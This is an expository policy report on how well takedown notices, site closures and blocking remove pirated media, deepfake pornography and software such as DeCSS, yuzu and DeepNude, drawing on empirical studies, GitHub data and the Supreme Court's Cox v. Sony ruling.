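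Counter-notices do little to correct these mistakes. Urban and colleagues found no use of them in either sample, and the companies they interviewed called them impractical. According to a summary in WILMap, a Stanford database of laws on the liability of online services, many of the surveyed companies had never received one. This is partly to be expected, since pirates seldom contest a removal. But having to give personal details and accept legal risk may also deter people with a good case, especially when the item has already lost its audience.

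Urban and colleagues proposed requiring senders to swear that the infringement claim itself is accurate, ending the mandatory wait before removed material is restored, and making it easier to win damages for false claims. Congress instead gave the Take It Down Act weaker safeguards against false claims than copyright law has.

### The missing appeal in the Take It Down Act

The Act provides no appeal and no penalty for knowingly false requests. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that it also does not require platforms to verify a request or the identity of the person making it. Techdirt's main concern is posts by queer and trans people and sex workers, because the commissioners who run the FTC have campaigned against pornography and LGBTQ causes. It also notes that President Trump promised to use the Act against unflattering posts about himself. Branum (2025), who works on free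 expression at the Center for Democracy & Technology, argues in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is US Law* that abusive requests would also harm victims by undermining trust in the Act.

The main reply is that time matters more here than in copyright. Li and colleagues, writing while the Act was still a bill, argue that every hour online adds to the harm and that removal must take hours, whereas the DMCA may take days or weeks. They still want due process, and suggest that a platform could hide a reported picture at once and then decide whether to restore it. A victim would then not have to wait for the outcome of a dispute, though an innocent uploader would lose some hours of visibility.

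The DMCA's counter-notice is also a poor model for intimate images as it stands, because an abusive former partner could sign a form and have the picture restored unless the victim filed a federal lawsuit. A platform that asked victims to prove they had not consented would often be asking for evidence that does not exist.

The copyright record weakens one part of the critics' case. Hardly anyone uses the DMCA's appeal or penalty, so the Act's lack of them may matter less in practice than a comparison of the two texts suggests. The error rates from 2013 don't transfer easily to the Act, because most of those mistakes came from software that matched titles badly, while a request under the Act concerns one person's picture. False requests will more often be lies, for example from someone who pretends to be an adult performer to get the performer's work removed, and a platform that doesn't check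 identities is unlikely to notice.

A quick review by a person who can restore a picture would help more than a formal counter-notice. The Act allows platforms to offer such a review, but its penalties give them little reason to. The FTC's complaint site is for victims whose images stayed up, so the agency will hear mostly about failures to remove images. Mistaken removals will stay largely hidden unless platforms publish how many they reverse, one of the figures Techdirt asked them to report by the end of 2026.

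## Before-and-after studies of site closures and blocking

Audits and notice records show whether an item disappears, but not what the people who wanted it do next. For software, their next step matters at least as much, because someone who loses one nudifying app may look for another. The best evidence comes from film piracy. Authorities have closed or blocked several large pirate sites on known dates, and economists have sales figures and browsing records from before and after.

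Film sales jump at Christmas and online viewing was growing every year, so simply comparing the periods before and after the closure would mislead. The researchers also follow people or countries that the closure affected less, and subtract the change there. If visits to pirate sites fall by 30% among affected users and by 10% in the comparison group, the estimated effect is about 20 percentage points. Economists call this difference-in-differences. It assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the closure. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the groups' trends were parallel beforehand.

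### Two closures with different results

On 19 January 2012 the US Department of Justice shut down Megaupload, a file-hosting site that reportedly accounted for 4% of the world's internet traffic, and seized its servers. In *Gone in 60 Seconds*, Danaher and Smith (2014) measured the effect on lawful sales using weekly digital sales and rentals from three major film studios in 12 countries. The closure affected every country at once, so they compared countries by how popular the site had been. In December 2011 about 17% of internet users in Spain had visited Megaupload or its streaming sister site, compared with under 2% in the United States.

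Sales rose more where Megaupload had been more popular. Danaher and Smith estimate that the studios' digital revenue was 6.5% to 8.5% higher over the 18 weeks after the closure than it would otherwise have been. They ran the same test on the following winter, which had no such closure, and did not find the pattern, so a seasonal explanation is unlikely.

Few of Megaupload's users became customers, however. The two sites had about 24 million visitors in the 12 countries in the month before they closed, and the estimated gain was between 53,500 and 66,400 extra sales and rentals a week, or roughly one for every 400 visitors. The real rate must be higher, because the data cover only three studios and only digital sales. Danaher and Smith had no data on piracy to show what the other visitors did, and without such data we can't tell whether closing an unlawful service reduces unlawful use. Tom's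 Hardware's *Research* describes a second study, of 1,344 films in 49 countries, in which overall box-office revenue fell after the closure and only the biggest releases gained.

The German case does include figures for piracy. Police seized the streaming site kino.to in June 2011, when it received 79% of visits to unlicensed video sites in Germany. *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) uses that year's browsing histories from 5,000 people each in Germany, France, Italy and the UK. Almost nobody outside Germany used kino.to, so the other three countries were the comparison.

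After police closed kino.to, its former users cut their visits to pirate sites by about 27%, far less than the site's market share would suggest. Visits fell by 4.5% across the whole German sample, and Aguiar and colleagues found no significant rise in licensed viewing. The drop was steepest in the first five weeks. A new site opened after four weeks and immediately took a fifth of the traffic. Four weeks later, the new site, the site that had previously ranked second, and a group of 17 smaller sites each had about a third of the market, so police would have had to close many more sites to repeat the effect.

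Knowing about other sites made switching easier. Visits to other pirate sites rose more among users who had already visited them than among those who had relied on kino.to alone. Press coverage seems to have spread that knowledge, since 46% of the articles about the closure mentioned alternatives and only 11% warned that viewers might face legal trouble. Among Germans who had never used kino.to, those who read about its closure increased their visits to pirate sites by about 35%. That group had only 100 people, though, and some may have read the articles because they were already looking for a pirate site. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Slow removal of child sexual abuse image websites*, a post by security researchers at Cambridge, raises a similar concern that people could use blocking systems as an "oracle" to find new sites. An enforcement campaign against nudifying apps would run the same risk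 if it published a list of its targets.

### Blocking one site, then many

To explain why closing Megaupload raised sales and closing kino.to did not, Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, point out that Megaupload stored the films, whereas kino.to mostly linked to films on other companies' servers. Closing Megaupload removed the films and broke other sites' links to them. After kino.to closed, nearly all the films were still online, and a competitor only had to list them again.

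Blocking is weaker than either because the site stays online. A court orders internet providers to stop connecting their customers to it, but everyone else can still reach it. Danaher and colleagues studied three rounds of blocking in the UK, using a panel of people who had agreed to let a company track their browsing. Every customer of the big providers faced the same blocks, so the researchers compared people by how often they had visited the blocked sites beforehand.

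| | May 2012 | November 2013 | November 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites blocked | 1 | 19 | 53 |
| Fall in visits to those sites | 80–95% | 80–90% | 88% |
| Visits to other pirate sites | Up on file-sharing (torrent) sites | Down on file-hosting sites only | Down |
| Visits to services that get round blocks (VPNs) | Up | Up | No clear change |
| Affected users' visits to paid streaming sites | No lasting change | Up 8% | Up 7–12% |

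Danaher and colleagues think the larger rounds worked because they made pirated films harder to find. If fear of prosecution had been the cause, visits to every kind of pirate site should have fallen. In 2013, visits fell only on the file-hosting sites, which had relied on the blocked sites for visitors.

Some of these results are less certain than others. For the first two rounds, the tracking company released only averages for ten groups of users, and the 2013 gain in paid streaming falls just short of statistical significance under a stricter test (p = 0.08). In 2014, heavy users' visits to other pirate sites were already falling before the blocks began, and Danaher and colleagues decline to estimate how much the blocks affected those visits. The research centre behind the study receives gifts from the film industry's trade association. A February 2024 follow-up by Danaher and three co-authors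 again found that blocking increases lawful viewing, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*. Danaher told TorrentFreak that the centre guarantees the right to publish whatever the results are.

Of the studies that Danaher and colleagues review, only Reimers (2016) concerns takedown notices. It examines a company that finds pirated e-books, gets websites to remove them and has them delisted from search engines. Sales of the protected titles rose by about 15%. This is the closest precedent for routine notice and takedown, and it worked for publishers who paid for ongoing enforcement.

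All of these studies measure short-run changes among ordinary users. Danaher and colleagues followed people for three months after each round of blocks, and Aguiar and colleagues for about six months after the raid. The panels include only people willing to have their browsing recorded, so they probably contain few of the most secretive users. Even so, the 122 heaviest users in the 2014 data still made about 78 visits a month to pirate sites after the blocks, down from about 264. Part of that fall would probably have happened without the blocks, because people selected for unusually heavy use in one period tend to move back towards the average in the next.

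The studies also measure the wrong outcome for intimate images. A film company's loss is roughly proportional to the number of people who don't pay, so a 27% fall in visits benefits it. A person shown in a fake nude can suffer the full harm from a single user, such as a classmate. A fall in the use of nudifying apps would probably mean fewer victims, but it would not help the people in the pictures that the remaining users make.

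### Who chases the removal

Keeping dozens of sites and their replacements blocked takes a persistent complainant. Moore and Clayton (2008), in *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down*, argue that persistence matters more than the law or the type of material. They compare, for example, phishing sites, which impersonate a company to steal passwords, with sites that host images of child sexual abuse.

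One study examined phishing attacks on a large online company in January 2008. Fake sites on free web space lasted an average of 4.3 hours when the company knew about them and about 115 hours when it had missed them. The gap was nearly the same for fake sites on hacked computers, at 3.5 hours against 104. The law and the kind of fake site were the same in each comparison, so most of the difference probably comes from whether someone with money at stake asked for removal.

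Child abuse images are illegal almost everywhere, and no host wants to defend them. Yet on the 2,585 websites that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline, recorded in 2007, the images stayed up for an average of 30 days after the first report, with a median of 12 days. On 41% of the sites, the images came back within 24 weeks. The IWF contacted British hosts directly and expected them to act within hours or a couple of days. But almost all the sites were abroad, so it passed those reports to the local authorities or a partner hotline, which had less reason to hurry. The IWF figures are old and the phishing data cover a single company, but neither limitation explains such a wide gap.

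Film studios, like the banks that phishing sites imitate, have staff and contractors who do little besides pursue takedowns, so their record is a limited guide to other cases. Someone who finds a fake nude of themselves has as strong a motive as any bank but usually no staff, no contacts at hosting companies and no experience of the process. The most likely complainants about the app that made the picture are regulators, charities and researchers, whose position is closer to the IWF's. Unless one of them has direct contacts at the hosts and the budget to pursue replacements, removal will probably be slow.

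### No lawful substitute

The film studies also depend on a legal alternative, which nudifying apps lack. A person who lost access to a pirate site in Britain in 2014 could subscribe to Netflix, but no lawful service will sell a fake nude of a colleague. Legal pornography may satisfy some users, but probably not those who want a picture of a particular person.

The lack of a lawful substitute for nudifying apps could make closures less effective than they were for films, because demand would stay in the unlawful market and move to whichever tools remain. Germany in 2011 is a close comparison, because licensed streaming was limited there (Netflix arrived only in 2014) and viewers of pirated films mostly moved to other pirate sites. But the lack of a substitute could also help. Someone who tried a nudifying app after seeing an advertisement may have no settled habit and nowhere else to go,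 and may stop. If the larger British blocks worked by making piracy less convenient, blocking could also deter casual users of nudifying apps, even without a lawful alternative.

MrDeepfakes, one of the largest websites for sexual deepfakes, closed on 5 May 2025 after a company withdrew a critical service. A week earlier, the House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tracked three other sites for 23 weeks afterwards. On each site, they compared the sections for fakes with a mix of other pornographic sections, weighted to match the earlier trend in the sections for fakes.

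Overall activity did not fall on any of the three sites. On one forum, the section for fakes had 737 more posts a week than the comparison predicted, and 111 more newly active contributors. A second site had 103 more AI-generated posts a week, although its sections for celebrities and older-style fakes showed no significant change. The third, an anonymous image board, had about 3,300 more posts a week in its request section. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts there, 86% asked for a sexual fake, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, co-workers and classmates.

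Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro interpret this as displacement, with users moving from the closed site to others. Their own figures suggest that displacement explains at most part of the growth. Over roughly seven years, MrDeepfakes had about 48,700 posts from 1,880 contributors, or some 130 posts a week. The first forum alone gained more than five times that many posts a week. Over 23 weeks it also gained more newly active contributors than MrDeepfakes ever had, though the same person can count as newly active more than once. Much of the growth must have come from somewhere else, and the spread of AI image tools during 2025 is the obvious candidate. The comparison with sections for ordinary pornography can't control for that trend, because those sections would not show it.

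The timing also makes the results harder to interpret. The first forum began to grow in mid-March, before the House vote and around the time a British online safety deadline took effect. The image board had been offline for 11 days in April and was still recovering. Only nine other sections of the board were available for comparison, so even the most extreme possible result would occur by chance one time in ten.

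The study is therefore good evidence that losing a major hub, with a federal law on the way, did not visibly shrink this activity, but weaker evidence that the closure caused the growth elsewhere. It covers people committed enough to post on such forums, so it offers little evidence about casual app store customers, whom a delisting might still deter. Its data end in September 2025, eight months before platforms had to answer removal requests. That duty may not change much on the first forum, which, as far as the researchers could tell, ignores copyright notices and offers no way to request removal.

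## Case histories of software removed from code hosts

Studies of closed and blocked websites track online services, but people can keep using a downloaded program after its web page is gone. The best records of what happens in that case come from disputes over source code, the human-readable text of a program. Programmers share source code on code hosts, the best known of which is Microsoft's GitHub. Each GitHub project has its own page and files, called a repository, and any user can make a linked copy, called a fork, in a click or two.

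Four cases are unusually well documented. DeCSS, released in 1999, unlocked the encryption on DVDs. DeepNude, from 2019, turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. youtube-dl downloads videos from YouTube, and yuzu ran Nintendo Switch games on ordinary computers. All but DeepNude drew complaints under section 1201 of the US Copyright Act, which works quite differently from the notice procedure in section 512.

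### Section 1201 and its ban on tools

Congress passed both sections as parts of the DMCA. Section 512 concerns copies of protected works, such as a film on a video site. Section 1201 concerns the digital locks that owners put on their works. Subsection (a)(1) forbids breaking a lock that controls access to a work. Subsections (a)(2) and (b)(1) forbid supplying other people with the means to break one. The leading appeal decision, the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley* (2001), quotes the test for access locks, under which a tool is unlawful if any one of these is true:

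1. its main purpose is to get round the lock;
2. it has only limited commercial significance apart from getting round the lock;
3. the supplier, or someone working with the supplier, markets it for that use.

The tool can be unlawful even if it contains no part of a film or song. The judges also refused to read a fair use exception into the section, so possible lawful uses of an unlocked film don't make the unlocking program lawful. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt groups of users from the ban on breaking locks, but the exemptions don't cover supplying the tools.

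Section 1201 also has no notice procedure. An owner who objects to a tool can sue for damages and an injunction, and prosecutors can bring charges in some cases. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that has challenged section 1201 in court, argues that a section 1201 accusation is not a valid takedown notice under section 512. GitHub accepts such accusations anyway under its own rules, and asks the sender for more information than an ordinary copyright notice requires.

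| | DeCSS | youtube-dl | yuzu | DeepNude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who complained | Film studios and their licensing body | US record industry | Nintendo | Public critics, then people who reported copies |
| Ground | Section 1201; trade secrets in California | Section 1201 | Section 1201 | GitHub's own policy |
| What went | About 25 of 66 sites after letters; one magazine's copy and links by court order | One project, for 24 days | The project, by settlement; then 8,535 repositories | The app, by its maker's choice; then copies on GitHub |
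| Return of copies | Faster than the letters could remove them | During the 24 days | Before the notice arrived | The same day |
| Later history | Other, maintained players took over its function | Still on GitHub in 2026 | Successors, some still drawing notices in 2026 | Original gone; similar tools common |

### DeCSS: an injunction against a file that was everywhere

Film studios protected DVDs with the Content Scramble System (CSS), an encryption scheme. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online extracted the decryption keys from a licensed DVD player. Johansen seems to have wanted to play DVDs on Linux, a free operating system that had no licensed player. The resulting program, DeCSS, also let anyone copy a film from a disc to a hard drive.

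The count of early copies of DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs, comes from a separate trade-secret case, the California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004). The program appeared online on 6 October 1999. Between 4 and 23 November, the film industry's lawyers sent 66 letters to websites and internet providers, and about 25 of the sites came down. By late December the plaintiff, which licenses the CSS encryption used on DVDs, had counted at least 118 pages in 11 US states and 11 countries that carried the program or linked to it, and about 93 were still up. The lawsuit set off a campaign to spread the code before trial, in which people handed out diskettes at the courthouse and wore T-shirts printed with parts of it.

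Eight studios sued Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, in New York under section 1201 for posting DeCSS with an article about it. In January 2000, Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered Corley to take the program down. Corley complied but kept linking to other sites that had it, and urged more people to post it. In August, Kaplan made the order permanent and extended it to links.

Corley's lawyers argued that an injunction would be pointless because DeCSS was already all over the internet. Judge Kaplan said this troubled him, but reasoned that accepting the argument would give anyone facing an injunction a motive to get others to post the same file first.

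On appeal, Corley relied on the constitutional protection of free speech. The Second Circuit agreed that computer code can be speech, since a programmer can learn from reading it. But unlike a recipe, which does nothing until a person understands it and acts, code can carry out its task at the click of a mouse. The judges therefore treated DeCSS as having an expressive part and a functional part, and held that the injunction targeted only the functional part. That made the injunction "content-neutral", meaning its justification did not depend on what the code communicated. Such a restriction must serve a substantial public interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and must not burden much more speech than necessary. The judges found that the injunction met this standard, partly because Corley had proposed no narrower way to stop instant worldwide distribution.

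Banning links was a harder question, because a ban might deter people from linking at all. Kaplan had required clear and convincing evidence that the person knew the program was on the other site, knew it was unlawful, and linked to it to spread it. The Second Circuit upheld the ban on Corley's links without deciding whether the test had to be that strict.

The court victory did little to remove DeCSS from the web. Salon's *A bug in the legal code?* reported that many copies were still online nearly four weeks after Kaplan's ruling, some of them on foreign or anonymous sites. By then, *2600* had replaced its links with a plain-text list of more than 200 addresses for readers to paste into a browser. The appeals judges noted in their November 2001 decision that the program was still widely available. Searches on AltaVista, then a major search engine, found 28 English-language sites posting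 DeCSS in January 2001 and 23 in March 2003.

By 2003 the original program was obsolete because other software could unlock DVDs, and many of the people still posting it did so as a protest. In a November court declaration, Touretzky (2001), a computer scientist who had testified for Corley's side, listed several free DVD players for Unix systems that included unlocking code or took it from a plug-in. One came from an engineering school in Paris and another from a Swedish university. Touretzky was a partisan in the dispute, but anyone could check his claim by reading the code.

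In February 2004 the California court reached the opposite result from the one in New York, deciding that the evidence had not justified the order against posting DeCSS. A trade secret loses its protection once it is generally known, and the judges pointed out that a worldwide audience had been waiting to download and repost the code. Section 1201 does not depend on secrecy, so the studios could win an order under it however many copies existed, even if the order changed very little.

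### youtube-dl: removed in error, by the host's own account

GitHub removed youtube-dl on 23 October 2020 after a complaint from the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA). According to Engadget's *GitHub revamps copyright takedown policy after restoring YouTube-dl*, the RIAA argued that the program defeated YouTube's technical protection and that its documentation invited people to copy particular songs. Users responded by uploading the code to GitHub again, and the company warned them its automated systems might ban their accounts, according to ZDNet's *GitHub reinstates youtube-dl library after EFF intervention*.

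The EFF wrote to GitHub on behalf of youtube-dl. Before YouTube plays a video, the viewer's software has to run a small piece of code and return the right answer. The EFF argued that any program able to run JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, can do this. YouTube does not encrypt the video itself the way subscription services encrypt theirs. On this view, youtube-dl does not break any lock and does only what a browser does. GitHub accepted the argument and restored the project after 24 days (Slashdot, *After Restoring YouTube-dl, GitHub Revamps Its Copyright Takedown Policy*).

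GitHub then changed its procedure. Lawyers and engineers now examine every section 1201 claim, the company leaves the code up if the claim is ambiguous, and developers can dispute an accusation before any removal. GitHub also set up a $1 million fund to help developers defend themselves. Handling complaints this way is slow and expensive, and a host with fewer engineers could hardly copy it.

GitHub may have been wrong about the law. GitHub's *Yout amicus* (2023), a post about a brief supporting a company that offers an online version of youtube-dl, reports that a federal district court found a section 1201 violation even though anyone can watch the videos. GitHub disagrees with that ruling. If its staff had read the law as the court did, youtube-dl might have stayed off the site, and the project's developers would have had to find another host or give up.

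The youtube-dl project is still on GitHub, though similar complaints brought down its separate website, as TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims* mentions. Because GitHub restored the project within a month, the episode is poor evidence of whether copies can outlast a host determined to keep them off. It is better evidence of how hosts can remove software by mistake. A trained reviewer can compare a film with its alleged copy in a minute, but engineers, a large company and a judge have disagreed about whether youtube-dl bypasses a technical protection measure.

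### yuzu: a settlement, then 8,535 repositories

Nintendo sued Tropic Haze, the company behind yuzu, in late February 2024, accusing it of "facilitating piracy on a colossal scale". The case ended a week later. According to Hitmarker, a games-industry site, Tropic Haze agreed to pay $2.4 million and to stop developing both yuzu and Citra, its emulator for an older Nintendo console.

Users had begun copying the code as soon as they heard of the lawsuit, according to The Verge's *Nintendo DMCA takedown wipes over 8,500 Yuzu emulator copies*. Yuzu's open-source licence permitted this. *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) explains that a developer who has released code under such a licence cannot later withdraw the permission, and that Microsoft was in the same position when it withdrew an AI model that people had already downloaded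 and shared. Tropic Haze's promise to stop therefore didn't oblige anyone else to delete a copy. Nintendo needed a separate legal ground to have the copies removed, and it used section 1201 again.

Nintendo's notice to GitHub, which GamerBraves dates to 2 May 2024, led to the removal of 8,535 repositories. That number is accurate and comes from GitHub, but The Verge wrongly describes it as 8,535 takedown notices, when there was only one. GamesRadar's *Nintendo hits 8,535 clones of Switch emulator Yuzu with a DMCA* quotes GitHub's explanation. The reported network of forks had more than 100 members, and Nintendo alleged that all or most of them infringed to the same extent as the parent repository, so GitHub acted against the whole network, including the parent, and nobody had to inspect 8,535 programs. Many forks are copies that their owners never edited, so the number of people using or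 improving the emulator was surely much smaller than the number of repositories removed.

GitHub could easily remove forks because it records which repository each one came from. If someone had downloaded the code and uploaded it as a new project, GitHub would have had no such record, and Nintendo would have had to find that copy separately.

GitHub followed at least part of the procedure it had adopted after youtube-dl. Before the removal, it gave the owners a chance to make changes and pointed them to legal help, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Nintendo issues DMCA takedown notice against over 8,500 Yuzu emulator repositories*. PC Gamer reported that one successor project stayed on GitHub after removing the code that generated decryption keys for individual games, so users had to supply the keys themselves. It also found the original code still online in many other places. No case about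 emulators and section 1201 had ever reached trial, PC Gamer added, so Nintendo's legal theory was untested when GitHub acted on it.

Successors were still appearing in Nintendo's notices more than two years later. In August 2026 the company sent seven notices in one day, which led to the removal of 401 repositories, 311 of them in the network of yuzu's most popular successor, according to the technology site tbreak. The 401 removals were under 5% of the 2024 total, which may mean that fewer people were copying the code or that they had moved to hosts that Nintendo finds harder to reach. Nintendo has money at stake and staff to pursue replacements, and Moore and Clayton found that complainants of this kind get results.

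### DeepNude: withdrawn by its maker, copied the same day

Of the four cases, DeepNude is legally the least like the others but the most relevant to nudifying apps. After Motherboard, Vice's technology site, reported on it in June 2019, its website drew so many visitors that it kept crashing. On 27 June its maker announced that the service had closed for good, and a Reddit user posted a link to a cracked copy the same day, according to the timeline *DeepNude Chronologie*.

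No court or regulator had ordered DeepNude's closure. Its maker, who went by Alberto, said he closed it because people were likely to misuse it, and wrote that "surely some copies of DeepNude will be shared on the web". Motherboard's *Creator of DeepNude, App That Undresses Photos of Women, Takes It Offline* reports that Alberto had earlier reasoned that someone else would eventually make such a program if he did not.

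GitHub removed copies of the code in early July under its acceptable use policy, after reports of abuse. Its spokesperson's statement, reproduced by Slashdot, mentioned a general objection to sexually obscene content. The removal did not rely on copyright law. A nudifying program doesn't break a digital lock, so nobody had a claim under section 1201, and the women in the pictures did not own the code. GitHub could act quickly because it was applying its own rules and did not need to settle a legal question.

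Copies kept spreading anyway, as Thalen noted at the time in *GitHub bans copies of ‘DeepNude’ app that undresses women in photos*. In mid-July the journalism institute Poynter (2019) reported that the code was still on a popular code-hosting site. It also described a 27-year-old woman in Singapore who had found a fake nude of herself, made from an ordinary photograph, on a sex forum.

Nearly five years later, in April 2024, GitHub proposed a specific rule in *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI*. It acknowledged that "there is always some educational value to sharing code" and that deleting code removes information other people may need. GitHub now bars projects that are designed for, or encourage, using AI tools to make non-consensual intimate imagery. Staff judge a project in context, including how its owner has configured and marketed it, so a developer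 who describes the project blandly has a better chance of keeping it up.

There is some evidence that such projects had multiplied before the rule. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE, 2024), a campaign group, told Microsoft that it had found a 20% increase in "nudification" repositories on GitHub. NCOSE was trying to shame the company into acting, and a count of repositories doesn't show how many of them worked. After the change, NCOSE reported in *VICTORY! Microsoft’s GitHub Takes Concrete Steps to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse* that GitHub had removed several repositories, including a widely used face-swapping program. It also claimed credit for the new rule, with little evidence beyond the timing.

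By May 2026 nudifying was an ordinary commercial service, with enough sellers for the FTC to send warning letters to 12 companies at once. None of the reports on DeepNude traces these services to its code. Alberto was probably right that others would have built the same thing, and better image models have since made the 2019 code unnecessary. The spread of similar services is therefore a reason to doubt that removing one program can end a category of software, but it doesn't show that the surviving copies of DeepNude caused the spread.

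### GitHub's totals

These disputes were exceptional for GitHub. Its latest full-year figures cover 2025, and Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026) reported their release in April 2026. The 2024 figures come from GitHub's *Transparency Center*.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takedown notices processed | 2,023 | 2,661 | +32% |
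| Repositories removed | 31,151 | 47,228 | +52% |
| Claims under section 1201 | 456 | 645 | +41% |

A few very large takedowns drive the number of repositories removed. August and November 2025 accounted for 23,387 removals, almost exactly half the year's total, and TorrentFreak infers that a few complaints hit projects with many forks. Removals also jumped in the first half of 2024, when GitHub removed 18,472 projects, up from 6,358 in the previous six months. GitHub's *The nuances and challenges of moderating a code collaboration platform* attributes the jump largely to a single takedown. It doesn't name the complaint, but the yuzu notice fits, since its 8,535 repositories would account for about 70% of the increase.

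Claims under section 1201 have risen tenfold since 2020, when GitHub received 63. Part of the rise came from a redesigned form that, from 2022, asked senders directly whether their complaint was about circumvention. Many more said it was, as GitHub's *Exploring an increase in circumvention claims in our transparency data* (2024) explains. GitHub's *Developer policy update* attributes the 2025 record to "a few very large takedowns". That explains the number of repositories better than the number of claims, because a complaint against a thousand forks counts as a single claim.

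In 2024, developers contested or senders withdrew only 41 notices, about 2% of the total, according to TorrentFreak's *DMCA Notices Took Down 31,151 GitHub Projects Last Year*. These figures cover only copyright complaints, so they exclude removals under the rule on intimate imagery. They also cover only GitHub's own site, and nobody has tracked how many of the 47,228 repositories reappeared elsewhere.

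### What four famous cases can prove

The low number of disputes suggests that these cases are not typical. DeCSS, youtube-dl and yuzu became famous because people resisted their removal, and DeepNude because a news report set off the backlash that closed it. Journalists don't write about a developer who receives a notice and deletes an obscure project. A sample of well-known removals will therefore contain too many failures, and four cases are too few to estimate a failure rate however they are chosen.

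One case is enough to disprove a general claim. DeCSS shows that a program can remain easy to find after a US court has banned a prominent publisher from posting or linking to it and an appeal court has upheld the ban. A quick response can also come too late. GitHub removed DeepNude's code within about two weeks, which would be quick for most hosts, but the first cracked copy had appeared in less than a day.

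Comparing the cases with one another is riskier because they differ in almost everything, including the year, the host, the legal ground and the size of the audience. Nintendo used both a lawsuit against yuzu's developers and notices against copies within ten weeks, and no similar emulator faced only one of them. It is therefore unclear from yuzu whether such lawsuits work better than notices, though they may well do so.

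Removed software can survive as a file, which requires only that someone still has it and will share it, or as a product, which requires someone to fix its faults, keep it working on new computers, and make it easy enough for people who can't program. DeCSS survived as a file, while other developers' DVD players became the products. Yuzu's code survived the settlement, but the company that had maintained it stopped work, and users had to rely on volunteers who might receive takedown notices themselves. When DeepNude's maker withdrew it, the product ended in a day, but the cracked file stayed in circulation.

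Surviving copies of removed software stay useful for different lengths of time. An abandoned copy of a downloader such as youtube-dl may stop working whenever YouTube changes. An emulator without maintainers can still play the games it already supports but may fail on new ones. A nudifying program that runs on the user's own computer goes out of date much more slowly, because it needs only a photograph and doesn't depend on a site that may change. Its pictures will look crude beside those from newer tools, but a student with a five-year-old copy can still use it to harm a classmate. Removing the maintained version would mainly stop people who want something that works immediately and would not look for an old copy or learn to run it.

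## Legal argument: can a takedown notice reach a tool or a set of weights?

GitHub removed DeepNude's code under its own rules, so nobody had to decide whether the law required the removal. An outsider's notice has legal force only if the host risks something by ignoring it. In copyright, much of that risk comes from secondary liability, which is responsibility for someone else's infringement. The US Supreme Court sharply narrowed secondary liability in March 2026.

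### Cox v. Sony: knowing about infringement is not enough

In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the US Supreme Court ruled in a case against Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Sony and other music companies had hired MarkMonitor, whose software detects illegal file sharing and traces it to a particular connection. Over roughly two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices. Cox warned the subscribers and suspended those who drew further notices, and subscribers could lose their service after 13 notices. Sony pointed out that in that time Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified.

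A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion for 10,017 works, or almost $100,000 each. Cox couldn't use the DMCA safe harbour because a court had already found that it lacked a reasonable policy on repeat infringers. On appeal, the Fourth Circuit threw out the finding of vicarious liability. That liability applies to a defendant who profits directly from an infringement it could have stopped, and Cox charged a flat monthly fee whatever its customers did online. But the court upheld contributory liability because Cox had kept supplying connections to people it knew would infringe.

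All nine justices voted to reverse. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended people to use its service that way. A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing that the provider induced infringement, as the file-sharing companies in *Grokster* (2005) did by marketing their software for it. Otherwise the owner must show that the service was tailored to infringement, meaning that it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. The Court found in 1984 that Sony's Betamax video recorder had such a use, because people could lawfully record a programme to watch later, and internet access clearly does too.

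Sony objected that this reading would leave the safe harbour without a purpose. Thomas answered that the DMCA only creates defences and does not make anyone liable. Section 512 provides that a service's failure to qualify for the safe harbour must not count against its other defences. A provider that was never liable therefore loses very little by ignoring notices.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win, because the plaintiffs could not prove that Cox meant to help infringers. But she would have kept open other theories of liability, such as aiding and abetting, which *Grokster* had expressly left available. Her main complaint was that the majority's rule removes providers' incentive to act against infringement. Congress had offered them immunity for taking reasonable steps, and under the rule they are safe without taking any. A provider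 could sell a connection to a customer who says another company has just cut him off for piracy. Cox's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that Congress's safe harbour would have no effect under such a rule.

Sotomayor was writing about internet providers, and the loss of incentive is probably smaller for hosts. Unlike a provider such as Cox, which carries data, a host stores the infringing copy on its own servers and may be sued for direct infringement, although courts usually require some deliberate act by the host. A host that takes a share of the sales may also be vicariously liable, a doctrine the justices declined to review. Still, the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) expects the ruling to make it harder to sue AI companies, social media platforms and online marketplaces over what their users do.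 It suggests that Congress check whether services stop following the DMCA, and perhaps make some of the law's requirements mandatory.

GitHub, at least, was still removing repositories over Nintendo's complaints in August 2026, five months after the *Cox* ruling. But Nintendo's campaign against yuzu rested on section 1201, which *Cox* did not interpret.

### The same test for a nudifying app and an image model

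*Cox* is a copyright decision and doesn't govern nudifying apps. The woman in a fake nude usually has no copyright claim. But a court deciding whether a toolmaker is liable for its users' fakes would face a similar question, and might well share Thomas's reluctance to extend secondary liability where Congress has not clearly done so.

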